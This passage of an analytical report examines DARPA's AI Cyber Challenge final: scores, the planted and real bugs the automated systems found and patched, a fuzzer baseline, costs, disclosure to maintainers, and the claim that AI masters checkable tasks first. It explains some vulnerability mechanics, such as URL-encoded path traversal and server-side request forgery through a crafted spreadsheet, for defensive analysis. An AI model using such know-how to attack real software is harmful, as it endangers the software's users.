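| PoVs | 365.1 | 29.0 |
| Bundles | 323.4 | 25.7 |
| SARIF verdicts | 36.8 | 2.9 |

The verdicts were the only scored work that the organisers marked against a label instead of by running a program. They made up about 3 per cent of the points teams earned and an even smaller share of the points available. A system that handled every planted bug and report perfectly and instantly would have earned 793 points, 13 of them from verdicts. If DARPA had removed the verdict points, all seven teams would have finished in the same order.

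DARPA gave little weight to the judgement it could check only against its own answers, dropped its stand-in for acceptability, and did not score explanations or code without a harness. Ease of checking wasn't its only consideration, judging by how it handled linters and the speed of patched programs. Still, the contest produced a great deal of data on tasks with a strong oracle and almost none on the others. This limits the comparison between the two kinds of task that the verifiability thesis would need.

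## What the systems found and fixed among the planted bugs

The organisers planted 63 bugs in the final. The seven systems together found 54 of them (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). A bug counts as found if at least one system proved it with a PoV, and as patched if at least one system submitted a patch that passed the organisers' checks. An incorrect patch can pass those checks, so the systems may have properly repaired fewer than 43.

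### Why older reports give other percentages

DARPA first announced 70 planted bugs. At the closing ceremony in August 2025, Carney, who managed the programme, showed slides reporting that the systems had found 77 per cent of them and patched 61 per cent. DARPA then recounted the planted bugs and arrived at 63. The numbers found (54) and patched (43) stayed the same, so both percentages rose. An editor's note under DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the correction but does not explain the difference of seven. Zhang and colleagues list the 63 bugs individually, 40 in C and 23 in Java.

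The older figures still circulate. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reports that the teams found 77 per cent of 70 bugs and patched "61% of them", which readers could easily take to mean 61 per cent of the bugs found. The host of DARPA's podcast also put the total at 70.

DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly states that teams patched 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all 63 planted bugs and 80 per cent of the 54 that the systems found. The announcement compares the 68 per cent with 25 per cent in the semifinal, which is also a share of all planted bugs, so the comparison is sound.

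| Round | Planted | Found | Patched | Patched, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 80% |
| Final, corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |

The last column assumes that at least one system found each bug that was patched. This is likely but not certain, because the organisers could also test a patch with their own PoVs.

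These totals combine the work of all the systems, and no single system came close to them. Team Atlanta's system, the most successful, earned credit for PoVs of 43 different bugs, including some real bugs that nobody had planted, so it found at most two thirds of the planted bugs.

### From the semifinal to the final

The share of planted bugs found more than doubled from the semifinal to the final, and the share patched rose from 25 to 68 per cent. Most of the rise in patching came from better discovery. If the finalists had patched the same proportion of the bugs they found as the semifinalists did, they would have fixed about 37 of the 63 planted bugs, or 58 per cent.

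Almost everything changed between the rounds, not only the language models, so better models may not account for all of the improvement. The table draws on DARPA's rules for the two rounds and on a comparison in Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

| Condition | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Nearly 40 | The seven best from the semifinal |
| Scored projects | 5, including the Linux kernel | 24, of which only Apache Tika had appeared before |
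| Time | 4 hours per challenge | 6 hours for a delta scan, 12 for a full scan |
| Model credit | $100 per challenge | $50,000 for the round |
| Computing | A fixed set of virtual machines | $85,000, which each team could divide as it liked |
| Models | Commercial models that DARPA specified by May 2024 | Newer commercial models, and custom ones with approval |
| Where to look | A history of fewer than 100 commits | One code change, or the whole code base |
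| Evidence for a bug | PoV, sanitizer and the commit at fault | PoV |
| Bugs a system could patch | Only those it had found | Any |
| Rehearsal | Example challenges | Three unscored rounds |

Some of these changes would have raised the totals even if the systems had been no better at finding bugs. In the semifinal, a system with a working crash could still lose the point by naming the wrong commit, but in the final it needed only the crash. The organisers also built the final on OSS-Fuzz, so the systems dealt mostly with one standard kind of harness, whereas DARPA had kept the semifinal's harnesses secret until the round.

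The number of systems should have had the opposite effect, since 40 systems have more chances than seven to find any given bug. But most of the 40 probably contributed little, and the seven finalists had another year and $2 million each to improve.

Every team spent more on models in the final than the semifinal budget allowed. The semifinal limit was $100 a challenge, or about $500 across its five projects. Even Lacrosse, which crashed early in the final and spent the least, used $631.

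Carney also reported that the average time to patch a bug fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The semifinal formula did not reward speed, while in the final a patch lost value every hour, so the scoring change probably explains part of the improvement.

### What a plain fuzzer found on the same bugs

Zhang and colleagues offer a more useful comparison because it holds the bugs constant. After the contest, they ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the challenges, with no language model. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times. Nearly all the finalists' systems included a similar component.

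The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted bugs. The finalists found 22 that it missed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found by a finalist but not by the fuzzer | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by the fuzzer but by no finalist | – | – | 2 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In C, the fuzzer alone found three quarters of the planted bugs, and the seven finalists found between 90 and 95 per cent. In Java, the fuzzer found 17 per cent and the finalists found between 70 and 78 per cent. The finalists' figures are ranges because the published totals do not show whether the two bugs that only the fuzzer found were in C or Java. The finalists' systems, which used language models, therefore improved on the fuzzer much more in Java than in C.

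Stenberg thought the bugs in curl were too easy and wrote that future contests would need harder ones. The baseline gives his view some support for C in general. The organisers deliberately made some of the C challenges, such as shadowsocks-libev, easy to fuzz.

The comparison isn't quite even. The finalists' total of 54 combines the results of seven systems, which together will find more than a typical one of them, while the baseline is a single method. But the researchers ran the fuzzer in laboratory conditions, whereas each finalist's system had to divide its machines among several challenges at once and could crash. This is how the finalists could miss two bugs that a fuzzer can find.

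Fifteen of the 22 extra bugs that the finalists found over the fuzzer were in delta scans, where a system knew which change to examine. Those 15 are half of the 30 bugs planted in delta scans, while the other seven are among the 33 planted in full scans. The changes that contained planted bugs were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, short enough for a language model to read closely. An ordinary fuzzer does not use the information about which change to examine. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the systems could search millions of lines of old code.

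Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the advantage. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which added only language-model strategies to parallel fuzzing and solved several bugs that the fuzzer had missed. BugBuster's result is harder to reconcile with that view, because it used models only in support, spent $1,100 on them, and earned credit for 41 bugs, second only to Atlantis. In C it earned 49.1 points for discovery against Atlantis's 52.6, which fits the fuzzer's strong result there.

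### Two bugs that random changes did not reach

The bugs that only the finalists found mostly needed an input with a particular structure or meaning. One of them, in Apache POI, let a crafted spreadsheet make the program send a request to an address the attacker chose, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. A modern Excel file is a ZIP archive of XML documents, so an input has to be a valid archive with the right XML to trigger the bug. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will nearly always damage the archive, and the library will reject the file before the planted code runs. A language model can work out the format from the code and write a short Python script that builds a valid spreadsheet. The finalists usually had their models produce inputs with scripts like this.

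One bug planted in Apache Commons Compress, for which the format was not the main obstacle, let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. The usual trick is to give a file a name such as "../keys", where the two dots mean the folder above, so programs clean up the path first. The planted code seems to have cleaned the path before decoding it from URL encoding, the scheme in which web addresses write a dot as %2e and a slash as %2f, since the correct repair was to swap those two steps. A file called "%2e%2e%2fkeys" would pass through the cleaning unchanged and then become "../keys" when decoded.

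A fuzzer could in principle produce that name, but it gets no feedback as it gets closer, because a name with one of the three codes correct may run the same lines as a name with none. Someone who notices that the two steps are in the wrong order can write down the name at once, and so can a language model. Other planted bugs required text that matched a pattern, compressed data, or a number that satisfied an equation.

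### What nobody found or fixed

Of the nine planted bugs that no finalist found, two were the curl bugs that required encryption or similar calculations. These must also be the only two C bugs that neither the finalists nor the fuzzer found. Four more were in PDFBox, where one easy timeout hid others.

Eleven more bugs were found but never patched, most of them in Apache POI. Several systems found some of the seven bugs planted there, but none produced a patch that passed. The four bugs in PDFBox also went unpatched, so the finalists patched at most 12 of the 23 Java bugs (52 per cent) and at least 31 of the 40 C bugs (78 per cent). The same gap appears in the bugs found. This is hard to reconcile with DARPA's statement that teams had similar success in both languages, at least for the planted bugs. DARPA may have been comparing the final with the semifinal, in which it counted 11 patches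 in C and only four in Java, or it may have included real bugs, for which all the patches were in Java.

The two patching agents from the earlier experiment help distinguish bugs that were too hard to repair from those left unpatched because of problems during the contest. Together, the agents correctly repaired 36 planted bugs, including nine that no finalist patched. One of those nine was in Wireshark. An agent inside Atlantis could repair it in the laboratory, but Atlantis allowed only 30 minutes per bug in the contest, and building Wireshark took most of that time. The finalists patched 16 bugs that neither agent had repaired correctly, though nobody has published a manual review of the finalists' patches.

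For seven Java bugs, neither the finalists nor the agents produced a valid patch. Four were endless loops, where the crash report does little to help a patching agent locate the fault. Another was a pattern-matching rule that takes extremely long on certain text, and repairing it requires reasoning about the worst possible input.

### The scoreboard

The table gives each team's points after the accuracy multiplier, from Zhang and colleagues.

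| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
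| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Apart from Team Atlanta and Lacrosse, the teams were fairly close in discovery. They differed far more in patches and in bundles, which usually needed a working patch.

The totals are not a reliable ranking of how well the systems could find and fix bugs, because several systems broke down. The next table lists the faults that Zhang and colleagues report beside the number of bugs and patches credited to each team. These counts include real bugs as well as planted ones and are derived from the published submission totals and accuracy rates. Trail of Bits (2025) reports the same counts for its own system, 28 bugs and 19 patches.

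| Team | Bugs proved | Patches credited | Reported fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | Failed on both Apache POI challenges |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | Scored almost nothing after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | Scored almost nothing after the fourth phase |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 28 | 14 | None named |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | Several, including a wrong setting for its model budget |
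| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | A bug in submission blocked most of its patches |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | Central scheduler ran out of memory |

42-b3yond-6ug came sixth, although it proved more bugs than any team except the winner. Without its submission fault, it would probably have come second. A credited patch was worth about 5 points, and a bundle about 3 more. If the team's system, BugBuster, had patched one bug for every two it found, as FuzzingBrain did, the team would have gained roughly 140 points and finished with about 245.

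Wireshark is the most likely cause of the breakdowns at Trail of Bits and Theori. Its full scan arrived in the third phase, and its compiled files could take up about a terabyte of disk. A system that did not clean up after itself could run out of space and stop. Theori's logs suggest that RoboDuck was still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. But the teams sent the organisers only some of their logs, so Zhang and colleagues present the Wireshark explanation as a hypothesis. Wireshark contained 12 of the 63 planted bugs, so a system that could not handle it lost up to 144 points on that project.

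### How much of the gap was reliability

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the score gap. This can be roughly checked for the top two teams. By their list, the organisers released 43 of the 63 planted bugs in the second phase and only nine in the last four phases. Each of those nine was worth 12 points with a perfect and immediate PoV, patch and bundle, so the last four phases offered at most 123 points, including SARIF reports. Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, stopped submitting after the third phase. The missing submissions therefore explain at most about 70 per cent of the gap, and less if Buttercup would have missed some of those bugs. The rest arose earlier, though some of it may also come from breakdowns that began during the third phase.

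The paper's authors include researchers from Georgia Tech (Team Atlanta), Texas A&M (FuzzingBrain) and the company SIFT (Lacrosse), as well as people from Kudu Dynamics. None lists Trail of Bits or Theori as an affiliation. The scores come from the organisers' database, but some of the judgements, such as the view that Team Atlanta balanced technique and engineering best, come partly from interested parties. The authors talked with all seven teams and let them review the relevant passages. Competitors who lost also have a reason to prefer an explanation that blames engineering faults, although the submission counts for BugBuster and Lacrosse leave little doubt that it is correct for those two.

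Team Atlanta had made reliability its first priority. It describes Atlantis as a group of separate systems, including three for finding bugs, that shared as little as possible so that a failure in one would not stop the others. One rule could still have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. To avoid patching harnesses by mistake, it skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, and hours before the deadline the team noticed in a test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names. The projects in the scored round turned out not to have that prefix.

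### What the results cost

The seven teams spent a total of about $359,000 on computing and language models, including $82,000 on the models, according to Carney. Trail of Bits divided each team's spending by its score.

| Team | Models | Computing | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $151 |
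| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $631 | $7,100 | $751 |

Spending on models follows the final ranking almost exactly, with only Theori and FuzzingBrain out of order. Breakdowns would produce the same pattern even if more model use didn't bring more points, because a system that stops working stops both spending and scoring.

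DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, whether a PoV, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle. A challenge cost almost $1,000 per team. But the teams earned credit for about 430 submissions, which works out to roughly $830 each. An average of $152 would require some 2,360 successes, so DARPA probably counted duplicate PoVs, including the 1,200 or more that Lacrosse sent for a single bug.

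The cost per repaired bug is a better guide for someone who maintains software. Theori spent about $1,600 per credited patch, Trail of Bits about $2,100 and Team Atlanta about $3,300. These figures include everything the systems spent on bugs they failed to find or fix. They are still low compared with many bounties, but a bounty usually pays for an unknown flaw in finished software, while most of these patches repaired flaws planted within reach of a harness.

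### A later run on some of the same bugs

OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* give a better idea of what newer models add, because the researchers tested different models on the same bugs. They gave five general-purpose coding agents the same instructions and three attempts at each of 51 vulnerabilities from the final. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, found 47 and fixed 42, at a model cost of about $10 per attempt. Claude Code with the smaller Haiku 4.5 found 23 and fixed 16.

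A single agent found 92 per cent of the planted bugs it was tested on and fixed 82 per cent, while the seven finalists together found 86 per cent and fixed 68 per cent. The agent's later run did not include 12 of the planted bugs, which may have been harder than average. The agent also worked in a laboratory, where one crash could not end its whole run. The organisers began publishing material on the challenges in 2025, so a newer model may have seen some of the answers in training. These caveats apply to both Claude models, so they do not easily explain why one found twice as many bugs as the other.

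The five agents differed mostly in how many bugs they found, which was also the main difference between the semifinal and the final. They found between 45 and 92 per cent of the bugs, but four of the five fixed at least 81 per cent of those they found.

On a wider set of 304 planted bugs, a fuzzer alone found 80, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 244, including all but six of the fuzzer's 80. The fuzzer had found more than half of the final's bugs, so the wider set was probably harder for fuzzing.

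## The unplanted bugs found in real projects

The organisers had an input that triggered each bug they planted, so they knew a system could find it. Nobody could know in advance whether a system could find a zero-day. A system that found one also showed the project's developers a bug they didn't know about. The finalists found at least 18 zero-days in the scored round, and one system had found another in the semifinal a year earlier.

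### SQLite before the final

The semifinal bug was in SQLite's full-text search, which finds the database rows that contain given words. A user setting up a search index can tell SQLite to split the text into overlapping groups of three characters, and can add options as pairs of a name and a value, such as "case_sensitive 1". The faulty code, shown in Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, goes through the list of options two entries at a time and reads each value from the entry after the name, without checking that this entry exists. If the user writes "case_sensitive" with no value, the code reads past the end of the list.

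SQLite had filled that memory with zeros, so the code finds a zero where it expects the address of a value. The program tries to read from address zero and crashes. Null-pointer bugs like this one are usually mild, and an attacker would first need a way to send SQL commands to the database. DARPA (2024) announced the discovery on 11 August and said that SQLite's developers had received a report through their own process. The developers had fixed the bug in the main version of the code by 17 August, according to a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2024).

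Team Atlanta's find also led Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, to test Big Sleep, an AI agent it had built with Google DeepMind, on SQLite. In early October, Big Sleep found a stack buffer underflow, an access just before the start of a block of memory. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown and exploitable memory error in widely used software. Team Atlanta had found its crash earlier, but nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit it.

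One of the practice rounds before the final used SQLite again, with a harness that ran any SQL it received. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes many crashes that the organisers had not planted, most of them unimportant for security. At least two were important, and SQLite's developers fixed them on 5 August 2025. Both were in an extension that reads and writes ZIP files. One wrote a byte just past the end of a 65,656-byte block of memory. Triggering the other required a malformed ZIP archive, written in hexadecimal inside an SQL query. Theori thought a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding either.

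In another practice challenge, Theori's system triggered an unplanted integer overflow in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. This took 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use. Theori had fuzzed the same code on many cores for many hours without finding the bug. The system flagged the bug in several runs but rarely managed to crash the program. FreeRDP's developers had already fixed the bug after the organisers copied the code, so the find didn't lead to the fix, but the fix was too recent to be in the model's training data.

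### Three counts for the scored round

Three published counts of the real bugs found in the final disagree. DARPA published its count on the day it announced the winners. Zhang and colleagues list every zero-day by project and crash type. The highest count is in Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, a May 2026 account of how the bugs reached the developers. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which helps open-source projects with security.

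| Source | In C | In Java | Total | Patched by the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 6 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 15 | 25 | 12 |
| Woeste | not given | not given | 27 | not given |

DARPA counts 18 "real, non-synthetic vulnerabilities", Zhang and colleagues count "distinct" vulnerabilities, and Woeste counts candidate issues that engineers reproduced. None of them explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues also mention that a few of the 63 bugs counted as planted were real ones discovered while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

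DARPA and Zhang and colleagues both state that every team found at least one real bug. But Lacrosse received credit for only one bug, apparently a planted one, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Team Atlanta found four zero-days, according to a talk abstract on *ATLANTIS*. If all four were among the 43 bugs credited to the team in the final, its system found 39 of the planted bugs, or 62 per cent.

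The real bugs were spread very unevenly across projects. Of the 25 on Zhang and colleagues' list, nine were in PDFBox, whose 167,000 lines make up less than 2 per cent of the code in the scored projects. Wireshark, with about half of the scored code, had one. Apache POI had four, curl and shadowsocks-libev had three each, and five other projects had one each.

Six of the 25 bugs came from delta scans, three in curl and three in PDFBox. In a delta scan, a crash could score only if it depended on the change under test, and both changes contained code that the organisers had written to plant their own bugs. Some of the six could therefore be accidental faults in the organisers' code rather than in the real projects. Woeste names curl among the affected projects, so presumably at least one of the three curl bugs was in the project's own code.

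### What kind of crashes they were

The table groups the 25 bugs by how the program failed. The last column gives the usual severity of each type of failure, because the public list has too little detail to judge the individual bugs.

| Failure | Number | Where | How serious it usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow in Java | 8 | PDFBox (6), POI, healthcare-data-harmonization | Can stop a service, seldom more |
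| Out of memory | 6 | POI (3), PDFBox (2), HertzBeat | Can stop a service or slow down the whole machine |
| Signed integer overflow | 4 | shadowsocks-libev (3), Little CMS | Harmless by itself, dangerous if the program uses the result as a length or a position |
| Buffer overflow | 2 | curl, Wireshark | Can leak private data or give an attacker control |
| Abort | 2 | curl, systemd | The program stops itself, often because an internal check failed |
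| Segmentation fault | 1 | curl | Anything from a null pointer to an exploitable error |
| Memory leak | 1 | Mongoose | Matters mainly for programs that run for a long time |
| Class not found | 1 | PDFBox | Often just a component missing from the build |

A Java stack overflow has little in common with the stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, despite the name. A program's stack records every function that has started but not finished, and its memory is limited. If a document format allows lists inside lists and the parser handles each inner list by calling itself, a file with a hundred thousand nested lists will use up the stack. Java then raises an error, and the attacker gains no control over the program. In a stack buffer overflow, a C program reads or writes beyond a block of memory that may sit next to the return address, so an attacker can sometimes take control.

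Fourteen of the 15 Java bugs are stack overflows or cases of memory exhaustion. Whether these count as vulnerabilities depends on which attacks the project's developers promise to defend against. Woeste quotes the threat model in which Apache POI's developers state this: "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". The program that uses POI is responsible for handling a bad file. The quoted sentence seems to cover all four POI crashes on the list, so POI's developers would probably not treat any of them as a security flaw. In the final, such a crash had the same base value as the buffer overflow in Wireshark.

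A security team would probably look first at the two buffer overflows and curl's segmentation fault. The integer overflows could also be a priority if the wrong number later controls a memory access. That makes three to seven of the 25 bugs, although a crash that stops a busy server can matter a good deal too.

### Why Java did better on patches

According to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, the systems patched 11 of the 12 real bugs in Java and none of the six in C.

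The types of crash may explain this result. A programmer can often stop runaway recursion or an oversized memory request by adding a limit, and a maintainer might choose the same fix if the limit is sensible. But a limit that is too low can also pass the automatic check, as a cap on a faulty loop did in the experiment on planted bugs. Often only one input was available to replay against a zero-day patch, and nobody has published a manual review of these 11 patches. They may all be good, but the 11 out of 12 figure mainly shows that the known crashes stopped.

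Even one input helps, though. In the practice round, Theori's system wrote a patch for SQLite's out-of-bounds write before it had an input that triggered the bug. When it later ran the patched program on such an input, it found that the patch was incomplete and wrote another.

### How the bugs reached the developers

DARPA had promised to report the real bugs to the projects' developers. Kudu Dynamics coordinated this with OSTIF, which the OpenSSF had brought in, and with Ada Logics, a company with long experience of fuzzing open-source software. Ada Logics reran the crashing inputs in several rounds before anyone contacted a project. Woeste explains that this was meant to distinguish the reports from the poor-quality ones that maintainers now receive in large numbers. Stenberg mentions that curl had recently experienced bulk reporting, when the security tool ZeroPath produced a list of more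 than 600 potential issues in the project's code.

Zhang and colleagues report that the coordinators then wrote to each project privately, sent the crashing input with advice on fixing the bug, and kept the details secret until the project released a fix or 90 days had passed. In several cases, the coordinators also sent the patch that a competing system had written.

Some bugs had disappeared by the time Ada Logics tested them because the developers had changed the code. Others, such as the exceptions in POI, were outside the project's threat model. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already reported one bug that the project had not yet fixed. DARPA says that maintainers found and patched one of its six C bugs at the same time as the competing systems. Woeste does not say how many bugs were in each group, so it is not known how many of the 27 the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. Woeste lists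 six affected projects but omits PDFBox and POI, which account for 13 of the 25 bugs that Zhang and colleagues list.

In October 2025, more than two months after the final, Stenberg was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl.

Woeste suspects that some projects fixed bugs early because the AIxCC teams had given them new harnesses before the reports were ready, and ordinary fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs. If so, a fuzzer could find these bugs without a language model once someone had written a suitable harness. The same may be true of many of the Java crashes, because it does not take a subtle input to cause deep nesting or an oversized memory request.

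Secrecy also works only if nobody else finds the bug in the meantime. DARPA released four of the seven competing systems on the day of the results, so anyone with a computing budget could have run them on the same projects while the reports were pending. The wider security community began to worry about this in 2026. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to an issue that several groups using language models had reported while the first report was still secret. An attacker with a similar model could have found it too. Bachmeyer therefore wants developers to refuse secrecy for bugs that language models find and to fix them in public as quickly as possible. This would give attackers less time to exploit bugs that several groups had found, but it would also reveal bugs that only one group had found.

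One of Woeste's lessons is that systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything, to learn which kinds of bug its developers accept. POI's sentence about exceptions would have been enough to hold back four reports, but the contest gave systems no reason to look for it.

### How the real bugs differ from the planted ones

Some planted bugs were easy to recognise once a system read the right code. Zhang and colleagues mention backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and that a patch only had to delete. Real bugs have no such labels, and developers and existing tools had missed them, so finding them is in principle a harder test. The difficulty varies by project because OSS-Fuzz already covered most of the projects, while the organisers added others to it for the contest.

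At least in Java, the real bugs were generally less dangerous than the planted ones. Ten of the 23 planted Java bugs let an attacker do something specific, such as run a command, write a file outside the permitted folder, or make the program contact a server of the attacker's choice. None of the 15 real ones did. The planted bugs were more serious because the organisers based them on past vulnerabilities that somebody had thought worth recording.

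The real changes to the code were also much larger than the ones that contained planted bugs. Stenberg wondered whether one curl challenge was a trick question, because the organisers' website listed it with zero vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues explain that some challenges contained no planted bugs and served only as places to look for real ones. The change in this curl challenge ran to 51,469 lines, compared with between 657 and 1,252 in the other four. In other projects, changes without planted bugs ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. None of the 25 zero-days came from a delta scan without planted bugs. The code may have had no bugs that the harnesses could reach, or the systems may have coped badly with so much text. The systems did a little better in full scans without planted bugs, finding real bugs in two of seven projects.

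The systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs. The number of real bugs in the projects is unknown, so the 25 they found could be most of the total or a small part of it. Both counts include only bugs that the systems could reach through the same harnesses and prove with the same kind of crash.

### What the systems have found since

The teams have kept using their systems, with newer models and on software they chose themselves. Woeste collected the results for three of them.

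| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Response of the projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, of which 36 fixed | the printing system CUPS, OpenLDAP, Ghidra |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed | PHP, memcached, U-Boot |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 elsewhere | not given | Eclipse Mosquitto, OpenLDAP |

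Maintainers have confirmed about two thirds of the finds from both FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta. Their confirmation is a better test than a crash because they consider how people use the software. The remaining third may include unanswered reports as well as rejected ones. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the final, where the systems had six days, a fixed list of projects and no human help.

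DARPA's extra prize money paid for part of this work. When that programme ended in March 2026, the total stood at 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, Cybersecurity Dive reports. DARPA and ARPA-H had awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million, or $10,000 per vulnerability. Carney said that some of 42-b3yond-6ug's Linux bugs could have let attackers disable devices that are common in critical infrastructure. That is far more serious than anything on the public list from the final.

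The finalists used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and by the end of 2026 the work had grown well beyond the scale of the contest. Trail of Bits has reported 2,036 potential bugs across 70 open-source codebases, and the projects have merged 466 of its fixes. The newest systems can quickly run out of bugs they can find in one program, as happened with curl, but an empty result is weak evidence that no bugs remain. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that earlier in 2026 Stenberg tried Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected users, and it found one vulnerability. On 24 August he wrote that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list too. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reports that a system from the security company AISLE found six more within days.

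## The claim that AI masters checkable tasks first

Two AI researchers published the best-known statements of the verifiability thesis in 2025, after DARPA had set the rules for the final. Neither mentions AIxCC.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's forecast

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei starts from the observation that some tasks take much longer to solve than to check. A sudoku can take a long time to fill in, but the finished grid is trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write.

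Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and good test cases save someone from reading a program line by line. The AIxCC organisers did much of this preparation by supplying harnesses, hidden functional tests and a PoV for every planted bug.

Wei then states what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

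1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that a better one gets a higher reward.

All five conditions concern checking a task, regardless of how hard it is to solve. Long addition meets at least the first four, because a computer can mark it instantly, yet Wei uses it as an example of a task with no asymmetry between solving and checking. The law is therefore broader than the observation about asymmetry that it came from.

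Wei's explanation is based on how neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network in small steps, and a fast, reliable check allows many steps with a lot of information in each. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions "would struggle to become popular", so the record is made up almost entirely of checkable tasks and can't show that AI improves more slowly on other tasks.

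In *Verifiability*, published in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that someone could specify as a fixed procedure, such as bookkeeping. He argues that AI automates work that someone can verify. A task suits AI if the system can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. He expects AI to "progress rapidly" on these tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts, while creative and strategic work lags. On tasks without such a check, AI's progress has to rely on imitating examples or on skills that carry over from other training.

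### Three claims under one name

These texts combine three claims that could each be true or false independently. Kim's distinction in *rethinking verifiability* helps separate the first two. Sometimes a system can check its answer to the problem it is working on, as when a programming task comes with tests. In other cases only the trainer can check, because the trainer has the answers to a set of related problems.

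**Verifier's law, as Wei words it, is that checkable tasks are easier to train on.** It would be in doubt if AI improved equally fast at two tasks with similar data, difficulty and training effort, only one of which was easy to check. A checkable task that AI still did badly at after heavy training would also count against it, but the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can always say that the task was impossible. That defence doesn't work for planted bugs, because the organisers had a working PoV for each one.

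**Checkable tasks are easier to solve because a solver can make many attempts and keep those that pass.** This needs no training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, a hundred attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

The system also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose the check accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f). For p at 2 per cent, this gives:

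| Share of wrong answers that pass the check | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |

When right answers are rare, a check that is wrong only one time in a hundred can still leave a third of the accepted answers wrong. Searching harder doesn't reduce that share.

The search claim would be weaker if more attempts brought no more successes even with a reliable check, which happens when the attempts all fail for the same reason. The two curl bugs that nobody triggered are a small example. The language models kept making mistakes in the cryptographic steps, so a reliable crash check could only reject the results.

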